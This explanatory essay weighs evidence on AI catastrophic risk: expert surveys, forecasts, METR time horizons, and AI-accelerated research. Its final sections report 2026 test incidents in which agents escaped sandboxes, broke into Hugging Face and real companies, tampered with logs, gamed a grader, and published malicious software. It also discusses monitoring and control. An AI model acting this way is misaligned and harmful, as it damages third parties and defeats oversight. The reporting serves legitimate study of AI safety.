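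Field also asked how well people knew technical terms. Only 21% knew instrumental convergence well or fairly well, and 63% had never heard of it or had only heard the name. Another term was "scalable oversight", which means methods for supervising AI that is more capable than its supervisors. Among people who knew it, 15% thought we could always turn a bad AI off, compared with 41% of the rest. Field concluded that some skepticism may come more from not knowing the research than from rejecting it.

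The evidence for this is thin. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking that people overstate the risks was −0.23, so one accounts for only about 5% of the variation in the other. People who are already worried are also more likely to read about the danger. Most of the safety researchers came from a Cambridge fellowship program that also funded the survey, so part of the correlation may come from a small group who knew the terms and shared the worry.

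The survey also included a more direct test, in which respondents read a short passage chosen at random. Three of the four passages warned about the dangers of technology, but respondents' opinions barely changed. A few minutes of reading is a weak test, but the skeptics in the institute's project spent a median of 80 hours on the subject and also changed their views little. Unfamiliarity may explain why some people have never thought about the danger, but it doesn't explain why well-informed people dismiss it. The most concerned respondents knew slightly less about practical machine learning, so each side can accuse the other of ignorance.

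The survey is also a poor guide to what AI experts as a whole believe, because only about 10% of the 1,090 people Field emailed responded. About 85 respondents agreed that researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Depending on what the people who didn't respond thought, the true share among everyone invited could be anywhere from 8% to 98%.

### How well the forecasters predicted AI

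By 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute knew the answers to 38 of the 172 questions in its 2022 tournament. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* gives the probabilities that participants had assigned to the AI results that occurred. Three of these results were scores on standard tests: MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long texts).

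| Result | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters more than the specialists. The superforecasters had expected the Olympiad result in 2035 and the specialists in 2030. Both groups were too optimistic about cheap green hydrogen and machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air, so their underestimates of AI did not reflect a general pessimism about technology. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and neither did better than a simple rule that assumed nothing would change.

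These mistakes should lower trust in the same people's risk estimates, but only in the part that depends on how fast AI improves. Suppose a forecaster sees a 50% chance that superhuman AI will arrive by 2100 and a 0.2% chance that it would then kill everyone, for an overall risk of 0.1%. If superhuman AI is certain to arrive by then, the estimate should double to 0.2%, still a hundredth of 20%. To get close to 20%, the forecaster would also have to be wrong about whether people could control it, and a mathematics test gives little evidence about that.

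The skeptics in the 2023 project said much the same about themselves. If an AI wrote better AI software and deployed it without permission by 2030, their median estimate would rise only from 0.1% to about 0.2%. Their forecast that AI will not displace people until 2450 deserves more doubt, because it depends heavily on slow progress.

The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy and their estimates of long-term risk, which is a reason not to assume that the better forecasters are on one side. But the accuracy scores covered subjects such as hydrogen prices and nuclear weapons as well as AI, so they are a rough measure of who understands AI. The four AI results are also less informative than four independent tests would be, because they all reflected the same rapid improvement in language models.

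### What the institute's panel expected in 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a regular panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, it asked them about a catastrophe in which AI kills more than 10% of the world's population within five years. Most people would survive a catastrophe of that size, so these are not extinction estimates. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the median expert's answers.

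| AI progress up to 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow: AI is a capable assistant | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid: AI matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical tasks | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The experts considered the risk this century about five times higher if AI progress was rapid than if it was slow. Both optimists and pessimists explained that faster progress leaves less time for governments and society to adapt. If they are right, people who underestimated AI in 2022 probably underestimated its dangers too. But asking the same person about both slow and fast progress encourages them to give different answers, so the question format may have affected the exact ratio.

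The panel thought smaller disasters were more likely. The median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage, and the median superforecaster gave 70%. Members of the public said 35%. The low estimates of extinction risk that superforecasters gave in 2022 evidently did not come from a belief that AI is harmless.

### What an average of researchers' opinions hides

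People usually quote surveys by AI Impacts for the views of AI researchers as a whole. AI Impacts is a research project that polls researchers who publish at leading conferences. It ran surveys in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. Its *FAQ* described the 2024 results as "coming soon", and most figures in circulation are from 2023.

That year 2,778 researchers took part, about 15% of those invited. One question asked for the chance that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%, according to JLW Newsletter (2026).

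The gap between those two averages shows how little either one reflects individual opinions. If five researchers answered 0%, 1%, 5%, 20% and 55%, their median would be 5%, an answer only one of them gave, and their mean would be 16.2%, which none of them gave.

The wording also combines extinction with permanent loss of power, so someone who finds extinction very unlikely might still give a high figure. It also matters whether the question is open-ended. Intelligibberish's *Only 3% of AI Researchers Worry About the Apocalypse* (2026) describes a University College London survey that asked researchers an open-ended question about what worried them. They tended to mention misinformation, job loss and surveillance. The account is secondhand, but the result would not be surprising, because a researcher who sees a 5% chance of extinction may well name a more likely problem first.

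In the 2022 tournament, the median forecast was considerably more accurate than a typical individual's because people's separate errors partly canceled out. But averaging doesn't remove an error that most people share, such as underestimating how fast AI will improve. Forecasters can learn from their mistakes on short-term questions, but nobody has had that chance with extinction. Being good at building neural networks also doesn't make someone good at predicting how governments will respond to them. Ng had good reason to distrust averages of this kind, though his own three guesses were based on no better feedback.

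The survey is stronger evidence about who is worried. Field reports that roughly 40% of the respondents saw more than a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes. That is about 1,100 published AI researchers, regardless of what the people who didn't respond think. In 2014 Brooks could attribute the alarm mainly to people outside AI research, but by 2023 that description was no longer accurate.

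## How fast AI capabilities have grown since 2014

In 2014, Hawking and his co-authors expected AI to advance far beyond its level at the time in the coming decades. Brooks thought that with spectacular luck, AI might reach the level of a lizard within 30 years. Twelve years later, there is enough evidence to test both assumptions. Measurements are plentiful for programming and mathematics, fewer for other work done on a computer, and scarce for robot hands.

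### How METR measures a time horizon

Most AI tests report the percentage of questions a model gets right. These scores are hard to relate to real work, and researchers learn little from a test once models get nearly everything right. Kwa and colleagues (2025) proposed measuring models by the length of the tasks they can complete, based on how long the tasks take people. Their organization, METR, timed people with relevant expertise on a collection of tasks, mostly in software and AI research, and gave the same tasks to AI models. Models usually do worse on tasks that take people longer. METR fits a curve to each model's results, and the model's time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts a 50% success rate.

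In a simplified version of that curve, a model with time horizon *h* completes a task of length *t* with probability *h* ÷ (*h* + *t*). A model with a 60-minute horizon would complete 80% of 15-minute tasks, half of one-hour tasks and 20% of four-hour tasks. METR fits the steepness of its actual curve to data. All these times measure how long the tasks take humans, and the model may need only a few minutes. A 50% success rate is far from reliable, and on the simplified curve a model with a 27-hour horizon reaches 80% only on tasks of under seven hours.

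### From one hour to 27 hours

In March 2025 the best models had a time horizon of about an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that by November 2026 public models reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months. Twenty-seven hours is about three and a half eight-hour days, somewhat less than the work week in the headline *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026).

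The horizon grew from 1 hour to 27 in 20 months, which is about 4.75 doublings, or one every 4.2 months. At 3.6 months per doubling, it would have reached about 47 hours. The 4.2-month figure depends on only two points, which come from different sets of tasks, so it is a rough check on METR's trend. Both doubling times are much shorter than the seven months METR found for 2019 to early 2025.

The table shows when the horizon would reach a working year of 2,000 hours if each rate continued.

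| Doubling time | Basis | Months from 27 to 2,000 hours | Date reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months | METR's November 2026 trend | 22 | Autumn 2028 |
| 4.2 months | The two end points | 26 | Early 2029 |
| 7 months | METR's trend for 2019 to early 2025 | 43 | Mid-2030 |

These dates are not forecasts, because Brooks was right that exponential growth usually levels off, and a model that could do a year of programming might still lack other abilities that AGI requires. But using the slowest of the three rates delays the date by less than two years. For the date to be 200 years away, the doubling time would have to lengthen to about 32 years.

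### How far to trust the trend

The growth rate METR measures depends partly on which tasks it uses. In January 2026 it enlarged its set from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number that would take a person at least eight hours from 14 to 31 (METR, 2026). The estimated time horizon of one version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6, while GPT-5's rose from 138 minutes to 214. Estimates tended to fall for older models and rise for newer ones, so the doubling time since 2023 shortened from 165 days to 131, even though the models were mostly the same. METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 long tasks and estimated the times for the rest.

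*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that errors in the estimates of how long tasks take humans affect the measured speed of growth less than the horizons themselves. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis, but a systematic error could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An estimate of 27 hours could therefore mean a true horizon anywhere from 12 to 62 hours.

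*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that multiplying task length by the same amount doesn't always add the same difficulty. Going from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks is much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. This makes some of the earlier growth less impressive than it looks on METR's chart. The criticism doesn't apply to the growth since March 2025, which started from one-hour tasks, above the easier range.

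Agents' performance on real work is a more serious problem for the trend. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) examined how agents perform in the company's own research. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks without human help and failed 75% of the complex coding tasks involved in running trained models. A 46% success rate suggests a time horizon of perhaps two or three hours on this work, about a tenth of METR's figure of 27 hours.

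Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, finds an even larger gap at an 80% success rate, where horizons estimated from benchmarks are 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. Naam extrapolated those benchmark estimates from another index, and employees may give agents some tasks that nobody could complete. Even so, the companies' own data are a good reason not to assume that an AI can take over a 27-hour job in an office.

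If the tasks AI can complete in real work were a tenth as long as those in METR's trend, but grew at the same rate, real work would be only about a year behind, because a factor of ten is 3.3 doublings. Naam says the gap is widening, which would make the delay longer.

Work that requires judgment is further behind. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). But newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 had reached "borderline above the bar" on this kind of task, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. It is hard to train models for such work because nobody can quickly check whether a new research direction was a good choice. The research group Epoch AI also found that the recent acceleration was mostly in programming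 and mathematics, and warned that it might not extend to tasks that are harder to check.

### A grasp of the world

According to Brooks, a dangerous AI would need a grasp of the world, an understanding of people, and capable hands or other tools. The Remote Labor Index gives some evidence about the first. It tests AI agents on real freelance projects that clients had paid for, and measures how often their work is at least as good as a human professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in *Remote Labor Index* (2025), the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. Thirteen months later, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

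An agent needs more than the kind of narrow routine that lets a program win at chess to do well on such varied projects. But the best agent still falls short of a professional on almost six projects in ten. The index covers only work that a freelancer can deliver over the internet, so an agent could do well on it without knowing how to act in a physical space with other people.

Mathematics has changed even faster. In October 2026 OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a famous claim about which problems computers can solve even approximately. Scott Aaronson reported in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that a specialist who had worked on the conjecture for years said the proof invented a completely new construction. In November a proof made with AI settled the Riemann hypothesis, a question about prime numbers that had been open since 1859. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*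 (2026), djbinder counted solutions to 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems within six months, more than from 1992 to 2025.

These results undermine part of Brooks's distinction between performance and competence. He complained that a chess program could not explain why its moves were good, but a proof is an explanation of why something is true, and other mathematicians can use it. The proofs show that AI can do original work of the highest standard in one field, which is strong evidence against Brooks's estimate of "centuries" for mental work. They are weak evidence about whether AI understands the physical world, because a proof requires no knowledge of what happens when someone drops a glass.

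### Understanding people

In June 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues, from the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford, reported in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. Donations are good evidence of persuasion because giving money takes more commitment than saying you agree.

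For judging danger, a system's effect on people matters more than whether it understands them. A defender of Brooks could point to a possible lack of understanding, but a better objection is that winning a conversation is easier than outwitting someone on guard or steering a whole society. When Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla had a chatbot covertly argue against people's views for eight weeks, it moved their opinions by only 1 percentage point, while one openly persuasive conversation moved them by 21 (*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, 2026). So AI already meets part of Brooks's requirement, but secret manipulation on a large scale looks much harder than some people fear.

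### Robot hands

Brooks's caution about dexterity has held up better, and his forecast about package-carrying robots still stands. In *Parallels between Generative AI and Humanoid Robots* (May 2025), he described the lack of training data as one obstacle. Language models could learn from writing already online, but no comparable store of hand movements existed. Companies had to pay people to do manual tasks and record them on video or with gloves that capture finger movements and sometimes force.

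Brooks pointed out that universities can't afford thousands of hours of such recordings. A large company could pay 1,000 people $30 an hour to record for 2,000 hours each, which would produce two million hours of recordings for $60 million in wages. Brooks wrote that the biggest companies were spending tens of billions on humanoid robots, so money alone is unlikely to hold robots back for long. It is less clear that the recordings contain what a robot needs, since a video doesn't show how hard someone is gripping a cup. Brooks later wrote an essay titled *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*.

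The lack of good robot hands makes some dangers less likely than others. Until robots can repair power stations and make computer chips, an AI that killed everyone would soon lose the machinery it runs on. An AI that took control and kept people working would not have this problem. That would also be an existential catastrophe if people could never regain control.

### AI research at Anthropic

The strongest evidence about an intelligence explosion comes from METR, whose staff worked at Anthropic from August to October 2026, interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data, including results for unreleased models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. This estimate applies only to well-specified tasks,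 although Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) gave it as the speed of AI development in general.

METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before, but would not have been surprised by a figure as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The main public evidence is an index that combines many benchmark scores, on which Anthropic's progress since October 2025 was 1.9 times its earlier rate. Other reasonable ways to analyze the scores give results from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and including other developers' models gives 1.4.

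METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. If the pace of progress has doubled from 1 to 2, for example, it would have been about 1.2 without AI. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training did not explain the change, and saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

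Outsiders can't fully check these conclusions because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying that it could help other developers move faster. METR was free to publish its overall conclusions and to disclose where they depended on redacted material, so there is little reason to suspect that Anthropic dictated those conclusions. But readers still have to rely on METR's judgment, and METR acknowledged that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

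Anthropic's own statements moved in the same direction. In a public report in August, it said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, a private version of the report called a figure above 2 plausible, although the company thought its central estimate, just below 2, was more likely too high than too low. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. On 10 November, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, based on what it expected from future models and not on what it had observed in current ones.

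Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's research and development work in August 2026, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. OpenAI said in September that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company aims to have a full automated researcher by March 2028. People at OpenAI still set the priorities and decide which results to pursue.

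### Whether the loop can sustain itself

A company can double its speed of research without starting an intelligence explosion. In Good's loop, each improvement has to make the next one come faster. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, separates these two ideas and divides the loop into three links:

1. Better models do more research work.
2. More research work adds to total research effort, which also requires computing power for experiments.
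3. More research effort produces better models.

Suppose a 10% improvement in models raises the amount of research work by 20%. If computing power is scarce, that extra work might raise total effort by only 10%, which might improve models by a further 8%. The following rounds would add 6.4%, 5.1% and so on, with each improvement smaller than the last. If computing power were less scarce, the same 20% of extra work might raise total effort by 15%. The next improvements would then be 12%, 14.4% and so on, each larger than the last.

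Davidson thinks METR's findings make the first link look much stronger than he had believed and the third a little stronger. The second link is the main uncertainty. He rejects the view that computing power strictly limits progress, because Anthropic has sped up without a matching acceleration in computing power, though computing power could still become the limit later. He now expects AI to take over AI research sooner, but writes that whether an explosion would follow "could go either way".

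Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, is more alarmed. RSI, or recursive self-improvement, is another name for the loop. He thinks a simple extrapolation puts full self-improvement less than a year away, and he criticizes those who were surprised by METR's result, such as Ryan Greenblatt, who had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. His criticism of past forecasts is fair, but it doesn't show that the second link will hold. Davidson's reading fits the evidence better, though it isn't very comforting. He expects full automation to make progress two or three times faster even without an explosion, and doubts that society could cope.

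### What the skeptics' replies still get right

In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* (September 2026), the computer scientist Cal Newport argued that nobody knows how to build a superintelligence or whether one is possible. He wrote that making language models larger would not be nearly enough, and that many key innovations were missing. He called the idea that models will find those innovations themselves "a rhetorical crutch" that lets people avoid technical detail.

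One reader replied that the best models scored at most 2% on ARC-AGI-3, a test of reasoning without language, in early 2026 and had completely solved it by September. Another said such tests measure contained knowledge more than intelligence. The mathematical proofs are a better answer to Newport than any test score, because nobody knew how to prove those results beforehand.

Newport is still right that nobody has built a superintelligence or shown that present methods lead to one. He may also be right about scaling, but developers no longer rely on scale alone, and much of the progress in programming and mathematics has come from reinforcement learning. Later evidence has most weakened his argument about self-improvement. Two months after he made it, METR judged, with considerable uncertainty, that AI was causing most of the acceleration at Anthropic, although nobody has yet shown that AI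 self-improvement can sustain itself.

At the end of 2025, skeptics could also argue that, sixty years after Good's paper, nobody had seen an AI that kept improving itself, understood its situation well enough to form its own strategies, or had lethal aims that its makers could not correct. On this view, existing models were powerful but narrow products of statistical training.

"Narrow" no longer describes models that write software, prove theorems and raise money for charity. The claim about self-improvement is now only partly right, since AI is speeding up its own development but nobody has shown that this can lead to runaway improvement. The claim about lethal aims still stands, but it was always weak evidence against the danger, because people who fear superintelligence would not have expected the far weaker systems of 2025 to kill everyone either.

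### The slow spread through the economy

Economic figures support Brooks's warning that new technologies spread slowly. Only a quarter of US businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau figures in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026). In a McKinsey survey (*The state of AI in 2026*), the share of companies reporting any effect from AI on operating profit was flat at 37%. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics found that output per hour grew 2.1% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, a rate at the low end of its range over the past two years.

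One reason is that AI speeds up only part of a job. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026) describes research by Demirer, Musolff and Yang in which AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%. Under Amdahl's law, those figures roughly fit if coding makes up a little over a third of the work behind a release. Companies still have to decide what to build, test it and persuade people to use it.

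Slow adoption gives most workers and governments more time to adjust, but it protects much less against an intelligence explosion, which would start inside AI companies. In September 2026, when most US businesses did not use AI, Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's new code.

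## AI models that entered outside computer systems in 2026

The concerned side would worry less about faster progress inside AI companies if developers could reliably control their models. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google each confirmed that their models had entered the computer systems of real organizations during security tests. Nobody had told the models to attack those organizations, so the incidents help test each side's assumptions about control.

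Developers run these tests to find out how well a model can break into computers, which helps them decide what safeguards it needs before release. In the usual format, called capture the flag, the model has to find a piece of secret information (the flag) in a practice system. Developers leave out many of the safeguards in customers' versions to measure what the model can do without them. Testing this way is safe only if the practice system has no connection to the outside world.

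### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

OpenAI gave its agents a test called ExploitGym, in which they had to find and use weaknesses in software. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents were supposed to work alone and without the internet, but they found ways to reach it and to leave messages for one another. In July, agents that were stuck began looking for answers elsewhere. They broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, ran their own code on dozens of its servers and obtained some private data. Agents also gained full control of one of OpenAI's research clusters.

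OpenAI found the agents through a security alert on 19 July, 54 days after one of them first reached the internet. Hugging Face had already announced the break-in. An OpenAI team had noticed the messages and the internet access in late May, but the people who dealt with a related outage in early July did not know how serious either was.

OpenAI blamed the incident on four behaviors: cheating to earn a reward, persisting with tasks that seemed impossible, communicating without permission, and taking on goals from other agents. It called the incident a "warning shot" and kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold.

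METR and the safety group Redwood Research also investigated. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reports that about 1,200 agents took part. Within four hours they had a cheat that worked on every task. They then spent days trying to make the scoring program accept it, and tried to tamper with logs. This was unnecessary because OpenAI's version of the scoring program did not run the check they were trying to pass.

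### Anthropic, Meta and Google

OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the three incidents Anthropic found. In each, Anthropic had told Claude to capture a flag in a simulation with no internet access, but the testing company Irregular had left an internet connection open after a misunderstanding between the two firms.

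- **Claude Opus 4.7** could not reach its fictional target, found a real company with the same name and attacked that instead. It took login details and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data.
- **Claude Mythos 5** published a booby-trapped software package in a public repository. Fifteen real systems installed it, including one at a security company, and the model used login details from that system to go further into the company's systems.
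- **An internal research model** scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the company was real.

Neither of the two affected organizations that Anthropic could initially reach had noticed anything. In September, Anthropic added a fourth incident, from January, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after trying and failing to abort its task. A wider search of about 481 million records found no other incidents as serious.

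Meta's case became public in early August. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) attributes it to a configuration error, like Anthropic's, whereas OpenAI's agents exploited a previously unknown flaw to reach the internet. Osmonbekov's *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) reports that Irregular had again left a connection open by mistake. Meta said its model had behaved much like those of the other companies, and promised a full account once it had the facts.

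Google confirmed its case in September, after a newspaper had reported it. Kerns (2026), in *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry*, explains that in May, Irregular asked Gemini models to retrieve information from a made-up company. The models had internet access by mistake, and a real company had the same name. While looking for the information, Gemini got into three companies' systems, but it reportedly took nothing, apparently because it identified them as the wrong companies. Google had not announced this earlier because, in its view, "the model acted appropriately", which is a generous judgment given that Gemini identified the mistake only after breaking in.

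Three of the four developers had trouble in tests run by the same company, Irregular, so these are not four independent pieces of evidence. But Irregular's tests don't account for all the misbehavior of recent agents. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* mentions dozens more incidents that METR has documented across the major AI companies. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate test in which the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access, and the model took actions that nobody had authorized.

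### Whether Claude thought it was in a simulation

In July, Anthropic considered its incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure" than a failure of alignment, a harness being the software around a model. It reasoned that the models had been told there was no internet access and had believed it. If that fully explained the incidents, better test setups would solve the problem.

By September Anthropic had changed its mind, writing that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on Claude's own statements about them. Mythos 5 had recognized early on that publishing the package would be "NOT okay" if the internet was real. It then dismissed that possibility, partly because the systems showed the year as 2026, which it took as proof that someone had staged them.

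Anthropic's researchers tested this explanation by restarting Mythos 5 partway through the incident with altered evidence. When they made it clearer that the systems were real, the model mentioned possible harm more often but behaved much the same. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The researchers also gave fresh copies of the model individual results from the incident without the earlier record. These copies were much more likely to recognize a real system, which suggests that working on the task had biased the original's judgment.

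Anthropic calls this biased reasoning. It calls the second fault recklessness, a tendency to keep working on a task even when that could cause harm. Opus 4.7 showed recklessness more clearly, because it recognized that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise. Even the research model's decision to stop may have been luck, since it usually continued the attack when researchers reran the episode.

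A more innocent explanation for some of this is that models do much of their training in simulated environments, so a model unsure where it is may have good reason to guess that it is in another simulation. Anthropic's researchers also disagreed about what it means for a model to believe something, but the experiments with altered evidence do not depend on that question because they measured what the model did.

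### A tool with no aims, or a machine that wants power

Brooks's 2014 description of AI as a tool without intentions fits these models badly. To publish its package, Mythos 5 needed an account, which required an email address, which seemed to require a phone number. It tried and failed to find money to pay for a number, then found an email provider that did not require one. Anthropic had not specified any of those steps. Each served the assigned task, but the person who sets a task for such a system cannot know in advance everything it will try.

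Anthropic's cases don't fit the idea of a power-seeking machine either. The company found no goals beyond the assigned task, no coordination between agents and no attempt by the agents to hide their actions. Opus 4.7 became much less likely to continue its attack when researchers added clues that nobody had authorized it, whereas a system that wanted power for its own sake would have had little reason to care about permission.

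OpenAI's case is more worrying. Some of its agents stopped working on their own tasks and collected access and login details that might help the group, as the argument from instrumental goals predicts. The attempts to tamper with logs also mean Anthropic's finding of no concealment does not extend to every company's models.

Yet OpenAI traces much of the behavior to cheating on the test. The agents also interfered with one another. Some refused to take part, and one called the activity "clearly unethical". Others took destructive action to stop a transfer of private data. One agent paused because it doubted that it was allowed to run code on Hugging Face's systems, then went ahead when another agent posted "GO". Mistaking that message for permission was a dangerous error, but it does not show that the agent was ambitious.

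Hawking's warning about AI that is competent but not malicious describes these incidents better than either picture. He was talking about superintelligence, though, and these models did limited damage that people could repair.

The incidents also weaken the first step of Ng's estimate, which relied on leading systems recognizing that people want them to avoid harm. Mythos 5 recognized that publishing malicious software would be wrong but justified doing it anyway. But Ng's full first step required a model that aimed to wipe out humanity, and no developer reported one.

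### Whether "rogue model" excuses the company

Jerry Kaplan, who teaches at Stanford and earned one of the first doctorates in AI, discussed the incidents in an October interview. *AI Doomers Are Wrong, Says AI Veteran Jerry Kaplan* (Lehmann, 2026) quotes him as calling it "complete and absolute nonsense" that AI systems will come alive, realize people are exploiting them and wipe out humanity. He wants public debate to address nearer and more obvious risks, such as cybersecurity and product liability.

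Kaplan accepts that some AI can do harm. He compares a chatbot to a dog that can bark but can't bite, and says that agents are different. The incidents support his view that AI can do harm without resenting people, since the agents did real harm and none of the developers reported that the agents showed resentment. But the idea of a resentful machine is easy to criticize, and Russell's and Bostrom's arguments do not depend on it.

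Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist, and Emily Bender, a linguist, object to the way people talk about the incidents. In *「超知能」近づく？*, published in the Japanese edition of MIT Technology Review in September, they argue that the hacking cases were essentially failures of security and that the phrase "rogue model" blames the product for what the company did. News reports did use such language. *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (Fatimah, 2026), for instance, uses it in both the headline and the first sentence.

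The companies involved were negligent in several ways. Irregular named fictional targets after real companies and left the internet connected. OpenAI had software that checks models' reasoning for signs of trouble, but did not run it on these tests. The company later found that the software's current version would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. The security specialist Katie Moussouris told Osmonbekov that she was surprised the developers "were not monitoring them in real time".

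Gebru and Bender's argument is strongest for the incidents in which test environments had internet access by accident. Anthropic agrees that its own incidents would not have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. The argument is weaker for OpenAI's agents, which got past a barrier that engineers had built and tested. Better engineering might have stopped them, but they also used previously unknown flaws.

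A reader can accept nearly all of this criticism and still worry, because the control assumption is about people as well as machines. If leading companies leave monitors off and escape routes open while testing their most dangerous models, it is little comfort that a more careful company could have contained them. In a letter, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) similarly calls "misconfigurations" unacceptable when the stakes are this high, and asks for federal standards on testing, containment and disclosure.

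People can blame the company and still examine the model's behavior. If a security guard carelessly leaves a gate open and a visitor walks in and takes something, an employer would still want to know why the visitor took it. Even if the company improves its security, the same model will encounter other poorly secured systems after its release.

Outsiders have seen only part of what went wrong. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to examine only events from 7 to 13 July, although its agents began exchanging messages in May and were still attacking OpenAI's own systems on 19 July. Anthropic has since agreed to give METR wider access, including to records from outside the period of Anthropic's incidents.

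### Narayanan and Kapoor's case for control

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make the best general argument that people can keep AI under control. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that AI is a powerful general-purpose technology, like electricity or the internet, and that people can remain in charge of it without a breakthrough in alignment.

Their argument depends on a distinction between capability, which is what a system can do, and power, which is its ability to change the world. Power depends on what people connect the system to and allow it to decide. A model might be able to manage a bank's accounts, for example, but it cannot move any money until the bank gives it access. Capability may therefore rise quickly while people increase a system's power slowly, in places where it has proved reliable.

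Narayanan and Kapoor do not want to rely on a model's good values. A model asked to write a persuasive email often lacks the context to tell whether it is helping an honest advertiser or a fraudster. They put more trust in methods engineers already use for other hazardous systems, such as limiting access, monitoring activity, keeping records and building in automatic cut-offs.

Narayanan and Kapoor answer the paper-clip story in a similar way. They argue that a machine would have to work reliably on less important tasks before anyone gave it enough power to do such damage, and one that took its instructions absurdly literally would fail at those tasks. Brooks also thought that engineers would notice this fault in weaker machines, but Narayanan and Kapoor explain how to make sure of it.

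Parts of the 2026 record support them. Opus 4.7 had exactly the problem with context that they describe. Ordinary safeguards also evidently help a lot when companies turn them on. OpenAI found that the instructions and software around ChatGPT could make a model more than 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure during the same security test. Anthropic reports that its new live monitors, which can stop a run, reliably catch behavior like that in its incidents.

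But OpenAI's agents also made the distinction between capability and power less clear. They gained access to Hugging Face and to OpenAI's research cluster without being given it, because they were good at breaking into computers. Software enforces most of the limits that people put on AI, so a system that is good enough at finding flaws in software can use that skill to gain power without anyone's consent.

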